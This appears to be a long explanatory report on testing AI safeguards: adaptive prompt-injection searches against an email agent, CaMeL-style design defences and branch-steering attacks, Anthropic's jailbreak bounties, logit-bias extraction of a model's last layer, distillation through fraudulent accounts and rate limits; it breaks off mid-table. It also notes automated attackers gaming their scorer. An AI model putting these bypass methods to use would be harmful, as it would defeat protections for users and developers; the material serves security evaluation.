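PIGuard did best, but the agent it protected completed barely half as many tasks as the unprotected one. Spotlighting didn't make the agent less useful, but it raised the attacker's median number of tries by only one. The defences did a little better on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that more tries would close that gap too, but they didn't test this.

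### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks follow the same loop. Attackers trying to get invoices from the email assistant would write several versions of a message, score how close each came to working, pick the most promising, and use the results to change how they write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop with people, with language models that rewrite earlier attempts, and with a model whose weights change as it earns rewards. They also calculated changes to the message from the target's weights, but this was the least reliable method because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

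If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, the search is close to guessing, so the researchers had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Automated attackers sometimes exploited the scores, in one case by repeating a phrase many times to make the target echo it. The researchers therefore checked the successes by hand.

A fixed list of attacks has no such loop, and its contents are public before the developer starts work. A filter that blocked only emails exactly matching the list would have an attack success rate of zero on it, but an attack with one word changed would get through. Real defences generalise better, but their developers often train or tune them on the same well-known attacks, so the score partly measures familiarity. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, concentrated on slightly older models because developers had probably trained many newer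 ones on the standard templates. GPT-5 Mini's results fit that suspicion. Without any added defence, the stock attack never succeeded against it, while the search usually did.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers normally mean an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers mean one who keeps refining the attack after seeing the target respond. An attacker can be either without being the other, so a test report that only calls its attacker "adaptive" leaves part of the threat model unstated.

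### Automated search against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt but were not told which defence, if any, was in place, so they were adaptive only in the security researchers' sense.

Contestants and an automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because hundreds of them made independent starts and the search had only one. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than a large group. A company that can't afford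 a contest still learns a lot from the search, but a failed search is weak evidence that a defence works.

### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers working on image classifiers had already met the same problem with adversarial examples, which in their field were photographs with slightly altered pixels. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the 2025 study, and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. A year later they and Anish Athalye published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which they circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that some defences had only disrupted the calculation that attackers make from the model's weights. This stopped the standard attack, but the images that fooled the classifier still existed and other methods could find them.

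Developers can generate new attacks against the current model throughout training, instead of collecting a set beforehand. This approach did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack it used.

The practice of assuming a well-informed enemy is much older than machine learning. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

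### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. One objection is that real criminals have limited resources, and a thief who needs a month of expert work to steal ten invoices will probably choose another target.

The objection is sound in principle, but it doesn't show that these defences are adequate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence. Even an outsider who gives up on the email assistant after fifty messages could make that many. The skill attackers need is falling as well. According to *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's source code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks that exploit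 them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60 per cent.

The feedback given to the automated attacker is less realistic than its budget. After each try, the attacker saw the agent's output and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score. An outsider who emails a stranger's assistant sees neither. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that an attack needs about half as many queries when each response reveals twice as much information about whether the attack is working. An outsider without this feedback may therefore need far more than 46 messages, unless they can buy a copy of the product to practise on.

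In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should report how much computation an attack needs as well as how often it succeeds. Cryptographers already do this with the "work factor", the computation needed to break a system. The researchers attacked ten open models with three jailbreak methods and counted the arithmetic operations. On the basic version of one model, Tulu 3, every method succeeded on every request within ten steps. A 50 per cent success rate took about 59 trillion operations per request with a method that calculates from the model's weights, and only 9 trillion with ready-made templates.

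These are small amounts of computation. The more compute-intensive method took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. The count also includes the computation of the model under attack, so a large model seems harder to attack partly because it takes more computation to run. For an attacker who pays a subscription, the number of tries and the hours of work are probably better measures.

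### How to state what a defence withstands

A developer can answer the argument about realism by stating the attacker's budget, which readers can compare with that of the attackers they expect. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to establish what caused each tool call. Its developers gave an adaptive attacker 200 tries per case, and the attacks succeeded in 6.56 per cent of cases on a Gemini model and 9.84 per cent on a Llama model. Those percentages are consistent with 4 and 6 successes in 61 cases. If the sample was that small, the true rate on Gemini could be as high as about 16 per cent, so developers should also report the number of cases.

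The strength of a test does not depend on the number of tries alone, because some attackers use their tries more skilfully than others. *AutoDojo* (2026) gave several automated attacks the same budget against DataFilter, a model that strips suspicious instructions out of incoming text. The best earlier attack succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, and the paper's new attack succeeded 33.4 per cent of the time. A developer who had tested DataFilter against only the earlier attack could have published the lower figure in good faith.

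*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running such tests, counts the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. This distinction matters because an injection that took 800 tries to find might work on the next customer on the first try.

Evaluations should also measure whether a defended system remains useful, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations leave out false alarms. A filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40 per cent of legitimate behaviour.

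The email assistant's vendor could replace its claim of stopping 99 per cent of injections with the results of a test of the November version. The attackers knew how the filter worked, could email the user and saw every tool call. They had 200 tries in each of 300 scenarios, using a named search program and two professionals working for forty hours each. They extracted the invoices in 12 scenarios. The assistant finished 88 per cent of ordinary tasks with the filter on, compared with 91 per cent without it, and the filter blocked 1 per cent of genuine mail. These results are harder to advertise, but a buyer can tell which attackers they cover, and another team can try to disprove them.

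### Defences built into the system's design

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because injections were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The best known of these defences is CaMeL, published in 2025, which five of the same researchers had helped to write. Their reason is a good one, but the omission means that the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to this kind of defence.

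CaMeL builds on a pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, that splits work between two language models (Garby, 2026, *The LLMbda Calculus*). Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send Julie a summary of today's mail. A privileged model, which receives the request but none of the mail, writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie. Ordinary software runs the program, calling a quarantined model with no tools to summarise the messages.

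A stranger's message can spoil the summary, but if the software works correctly, no number of messages can add a line that forwards the invoices. This part of the claim therefore doesn't need to specify an attacker budget.

Some requests leave more room for attack because the plan itself depends on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send a contract to whatever address is in Bob's latest email. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels against security rules before every tool call. The rules might forbid sending a private file to an address taken from an outside source.

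*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the reported drawbacks of these defences. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with the CaMeL defence completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text.

That modest drop in task completion depends on the benchmark. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the agent discovers halfway through that it has to log in. CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

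Less restrictive defences left the agent able to complete some tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53 per cent of tasks when nobody was attacking, and 38 per cent of attacks succeeded. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, cut the attack success rate to 1.7 per cent but also cut task completion to 7 per cent. With DRIFT, which lets the agent depart from its plan if the change passes a check, 0.8 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 30 per cent of tasks.

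MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model, looks like the best compromise only if attackers don't adapt. Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical route, since MetaSecAlign completed 55 per cent of their tasks and let through 9 per cent of attacks. But they used a single stock attack, and Nasr and colleagues beat the same defence 96 per cent of the time with adaptive attacks.

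Stronger models may lose less performance when they have to follow a fixed plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

They also found that CaMeL can fail when agents work in a team, even if every agent runs it. In one example, an agent looks up job applicants in a database and a coordinating agent passes the results to a third agent, which sends messages. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so it trusts instructions hidden in the database. As a result, the applicants' details went to a stranger. On a team version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9 per cent to 0.2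 per cent, and all the remaining successes took this route. A revised version that sends instructions and data between agents separately reduced the rate to zero, but also reduced usefulness on the maintenance tasks by about 3 more points. These were stock attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the argument from the design is stronger evidence of the revised version's security than the zero success rate.

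Adaptive tests of design-level defences are still scarce. Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools, attacked Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of a stock attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to fool the language model that sets its permissions succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from about 45 to 26 per cent. The researchers tried only one handmade template, and they suspect that disguising the malicious instruction also made it less persuasive to the agent. *AutoDojo*'s stronger search succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent, compared with 28.0 per cent against PIGuard and 52.4 per cent with no defence. This result is encouraging for defences that limit what an agent may do, but it is well short of a guarantee.

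An attacker who can't change the plan can still try to influence the choices within it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the fixed-plan design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as the notice, and the agent clicks on it while following its plan exactly. The researchers call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two claims a developer might make: that the agent takes only actions in the approved plan, and that the outcome stays within what the user authorised. CaMeL's fixed plan guarantees only the first, though most users would assume it also guarantees the second.

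## A misuse filter tested by paid red-teamers and then rebuilt

Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that other developers had finished and published. Anthropic instead paid outsiders to attack one of its own safeguards, changed the design and then paid people to attack it again. The safeguard, a filter called Constitutional Classifiers, guards against jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. Its early versions covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

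### How the filter works

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. It learns from labelled examples, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic made these artificially. Staff first wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote questions and answers for every category on the list. Software translated and rephrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would depend less on particular wordings. The list of permitted subjects is essential because it helps to stop the classifiers from blocking harmless chemistry. When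 a new threat appears, staff can add a rule and generate new examples.

The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's message. The other scored the answer while the model was still writing it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the score crossed a threshold, the software cut the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more harmless answers, such as help with homework.

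Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed on a sample of real attack attempts. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safeguards, and training the model to refuse lowered that only to 14 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent with the input classifier and to 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

### An invited bounty and a public challenge

The filter's main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a subject and produce detailed, specific answers. They reason that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs help at many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a jailbreak gets a good answer 60 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting good answers at every step of a ten-step process is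 0.6 per cent (0.6^10). Real steps are unlikely to be independent or equally hard, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of risk.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. Another model marked each answer against a checklist of key facts, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers put in 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the low end of that range, as "over 3,000 hours".

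None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but many of the best reports owed more to exploiting the marking scheme than to beating the filter. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions. One report at first looked like a complete success, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is fair in a study of classifiers, but a product with the same bug would still have leaked the information.

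The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The company then trained a lighter version to block requests about chemical weapons. This version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The paper's summary gives the low refusal rate a few lines after the thousands of hours of red-teaming, but the bounty's participants had attacked the prototype, not the lighter version.

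In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demo of its filter to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Two days later, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the method, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

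The demo was easier to beat than a real product would be. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a poisoning would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated the most persistent users and updated the filter.

### The redesign

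According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of the classifiers and found universal jailbreaks, which led Anthropic to change the design. One basic problem was that each classifier checked only the request or only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an "exchange" classifier, which checks the two together. It was harder to bypass but needed 50 per cent more compute to run.

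To reduce the computation the filter needed, Cunningham and colleagues added a first check called a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as intermediate steps. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has already calculated the activations, the probe needs little extra computation. For one mid-sized open model, they put it at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

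The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the exchange classifier. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores. The probe can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because flagging an exchange only sends it to the classifier. The two checks tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The table compares the rounds. Anthropic gave no figure where there is a dash.

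| | Bounty on the prototype | Automated test of the lighter version | Public challenge | Bounty on the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 183 active | none | 339 | – |
| Hours of attack | about 4,720 | none | about 3,700 | about 1,736 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | none | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | none | $55,000 | – |
| Questions a universal jailbreak had to answer | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
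| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic refused | about 44% | 0.38 points more than unguarded | – | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% | – | about 1% |

The redesign clearly needs much less computing power. Anthropic also describes its refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic, which makes the drop from that version about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often the filter refuses the people it affects most. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student will probably be refused far more often than once in 2,000 requests.

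The testing suggests, but not conclusively, that the final design is harder to break than the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the previous generation and one in 198,000 queries to the final design. If the final design had been no better, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers in general, because testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across all three designs that use one, less than half the previous generation's rate. However, Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions between rounds, so the results are not perfectly comparable.

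### Hours to break a safeguard

UK AISI measures safeguards with a form of time-to-bypass: the working time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that unlocked help with biological misuse. For the second, the experts had to develop a new attack, which took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

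The most recent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also puts the time at about six hours. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7-hour one, which concerned biology rather than hacking.

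How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend more on the subject of the request than on the model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of requests, so a strong result on bioweapons gives almost no information about how well a model resists requests for help with fraud. Even with the best weapons filter available, the email assistant could still forward the invoices to a stranger.

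UK AISI's figures usually each come from a single success by one team, and another team might have taken an afternoon or a week. Experts also get faster as they collect techniques. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the working time needed to jailbreak the next model could fall even if its safeguards were no weaker.

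The hours reported for a bounty add up the work of many people, so a thousand people trying for an hour each would produce a large total and might find almost nothing. Dividing the totals by the number of participants gives about 26 hours each in the invited bounty and 11 in the public challenge. Testers who found universal jailbreaks against the previous generation of the filter reported needing 27 hours on average, and the only universal jailbreak found against the first exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many participants probably gave up well before attacks start to work.

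### What a bounty shows

A bounty shows whether a particular group of people succeeded for a particular prize under particular rules. Under the zero-success bound, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is still compatible with finding one about every 580 hours of similar work, and more skilled attackers may find them faster. The best evidence in the series that an unclaimed prize doesn't mean a safeguard is unbreakable comes from one of the intermediate designs. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

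Prize rules also determine what testers look for. In the first bounty, an answer qualified for a prize if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so testers had little reason to seek more. Anthropic later added a bonus for more detailed answers and moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones. Willison (2025) criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks from the start, arguing that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The objection has some force, because a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one good answer. Anthropic's argument about long chains of steps applies mainly to amateurs.

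The same disagreement arose in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that a bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. 0DIN, which has an interest because it runs a competing bounty programme, says it already had 11 working jailbreaks. These statements can all be true, because 0DIN counts any working bypass, while Anthropic was counting only those that remove the safeguards almost entirely.

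In July Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards, from informational to critical. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw. Although the scale is only a draft, and a developer has a reason to give low grades to attacks on its own product, it is more informative than a count of jailbreaks.

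### Raising the cost and detecting attempts

Anthropic says in its Fable 5 announcement that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants the remaining ones to be "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them". OpenAI likewise combines a model trained to refuse with classifiers and later detection of abuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who keeps trying would still have many chances to get through.

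This is a reasonable goal, and there is some evidence that the filter hinders attackers even when an attack gets through, because attacks that evade it often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a hard science test fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer and lack the expertise to notice. But the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

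The wider protection also interferes with more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a large "safety margin", which blocks many requests that are probably harmless. When a classifier is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is less annoying than a refusal. Anthropic says that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. We can't compare this figure directly with the earlier 0.05 per cent, which counts single requests on a much narrower range of subjects, but biologists and security researchers will notice the difference. Anthropic reports that many users have complained, and it later changed the biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests.

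The claim about detection is harder to assess, because the bounty results don't include how quickly Anthropic's monitoring would have caught the participants. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. Suppose an expert needs six hours to develop a jailbreak. If monitoring flags the account after two hours of failed attempts and someone closes it, the safeguard has worked even though it was breakable. If the alert comes on a Friday and nobody reads it until Monday, the attacker can finish the jailbreak and use it over the weekend. A test of the developers' argument would have to measure both how long attackers take to develop a jailbreak and how long the monitoring team takes to stop them.

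## Rate limits and API restrictions against copying a model

Copying a model takes thousands or millions of queries, whereas a jailbreak has to work only once. A cap on queries should therefore hinder copying more than most other attacks, but only if attackers can't open more accounts.

Developers usually sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answers. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Some copiers try to calculate the weights, while others train their own model on the answers so that it performs about as well.

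### Calculating a model's last layer

Ordinary customers could once compute part of a commercial model's weights for a few dollars. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack that did this to models OpenAI has since retired or replaced, by exploiting the last step of the model's calculation.

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. Its last layer is a table of weights, **W**, with *h* columns and one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying **W** by the hidden vector gives every token a score, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The table has far more rows than columns. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

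Suppose a tiny model knows four words and has a hidden size of two. Three prompts produce these scores:

| Word | Row of **W** | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| later | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The attacker sees only the scores. Prompt C's scores equal A's plus B's, and the scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A's and B's. If the four scores could vary freely, they would not keep fitting this pattern, so the attacker concludes that the hidden size is two.

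The scores for A and B also reveal the last layer up to a transformation. Placed side by side, the scores form a table of four rows and two columns, which equals **W** multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. The attacker can't determine the unknown table, because a model with doubled weights in **W** and halved hidden vectors would give the same scores.

With a real model, the attacker needs slightly more than *h* prompts. Rounding errors prevent the sums from matching exactly, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the variation fell to almost nothing after about 2,048 directions. The method found the hidden size of five out of six open models to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model effectively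 uses only 757 dimensions.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit bias option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The attackers raised four tokens at a time by the same large amount, so that they appeared in the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting the log-probabilities then gave the differences between the original scores. At four scores per query, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

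| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the attack in advance and confirmed that all five sizes were right. Carlini and colleagues warned every other service they knew to be vulnerable and deleted the data afterwards. They withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request and did not extract those models' last layers.

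The attack stole only the model's last layer, which in a Llama model with 7 billion weights holds about 131 million, or roughly 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the theft and no obvious way to reach the other layers. Their result matters more as a warning about API design, because two options that looked harmless were enough to leak exact weights.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several such changes. A provider could remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of tokens the model must not use. It could also stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. For ada, this would only have raised the bill from $4 to about $40.

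A cap on the query rate would have been a far bigger obstacle to the attacker than the price of the queries. Extracting ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, which would take about 230 days at 60 a minute. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in a little over two days. Carlini and colleagues therefore note that a cap works only if the provider pools the queries of all its users, and that pooling them creates privacy risks.

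### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Someone who wants to copy only a model's abilities can use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Removing logit bias from an API doesn't prevent distillation, because the provider still has to return the answers that customers pay for.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts.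 One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The requests were mostly innocuous individually. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a model to reason.

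Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and other companies' reports of the same activity. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other developers and tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, which the copiers had often abused.

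Larger campaigns followed. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). OpenAI reported coordinated extraction from its models and now works with Anthropic and Google to detect such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later count for Alibaba of 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

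Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers these later cases. According to ClawBeat's summary of the findings, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), copiers used stolen credit cards and API keys, silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Rate limits cannot prevent the purchase of transcripts, because those conversations have already taken place.

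The US government made similar accusations two days before Anthropic's September report. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six named firms, including the three from February, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these firms' strategy.

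China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. This is a fair point about the technique, but the statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the false accounts, which are the more serious part of the allegation. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the dispute in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard practice.

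How much the copying helped is much less certain than whether it happened. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the main question, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges doesn't measure the benefit either, since 150,000 well-chosen answers might teach a model more than several million repetitive ones. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The core allegation is still plausible, but the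 claim that distillation is central to these companies' progress needs better evidence.

### How a rate limit works

Many rate limiters use a method called a token bucket, in which a "token" is a permit to make one request, not a piece of text. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of permits and refills at a steady rate. Every request uses one, and the server rejects requests while the bucket is empty. The refill rate limits long-run use, while the size of the bucket limits how many requests a user can make in a burst. A provider can also require more permits for longer requests.

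The provider has to decide whether to assign a bucket to each API key or to each organisation. If every key has its own, a customer can multiply its allowance by creating more keys. A cap per organisation prevents this because all of a customer's keys and employees draw on the same bucket, but a customer who registers as 100 organisations still gets 100 buckets.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 0.1 per cent of tries, so an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. A script sending one request a second would make that many in about 17 minutes. The table shows the effect of a cap of 50 tries a day.

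| Protection | Attacker's tries per day | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
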